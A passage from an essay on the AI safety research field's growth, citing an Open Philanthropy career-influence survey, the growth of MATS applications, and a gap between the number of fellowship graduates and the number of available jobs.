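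Concentrated funding is a less convincing explanation for recent changes, because the number of large funders rose after 2020. It may explain more about who joined the field. In 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked what had most influenced their careers. For 60% of the 329 respondents, the top four influences included at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's field-building team funded. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%. Yudkowsky's writing came up in 11% of the answers, and Bostrom's in 4%.

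The funder ran this survey and found some respondents through the programmes it paid for, so 60% is probably too high. The survey also covered risks other than AI. But the difference between 25% and 11% suggests that many people now come across the founders' ideas through a student group, if at all. Whoever writes the group's reading list can decide how much Yudkowsky to include.

Training programmes have since become very large for the size of the field. Applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025. If the field keeps growing by about 21% a year, it will add some 230 jobs, or one for every ten of those fellows. Some of the others will find work at companies and universities left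 out of the count, but most will probably have to do something else. The people who hire may therefore affect the field's future views more than the mentors who train the fellows.
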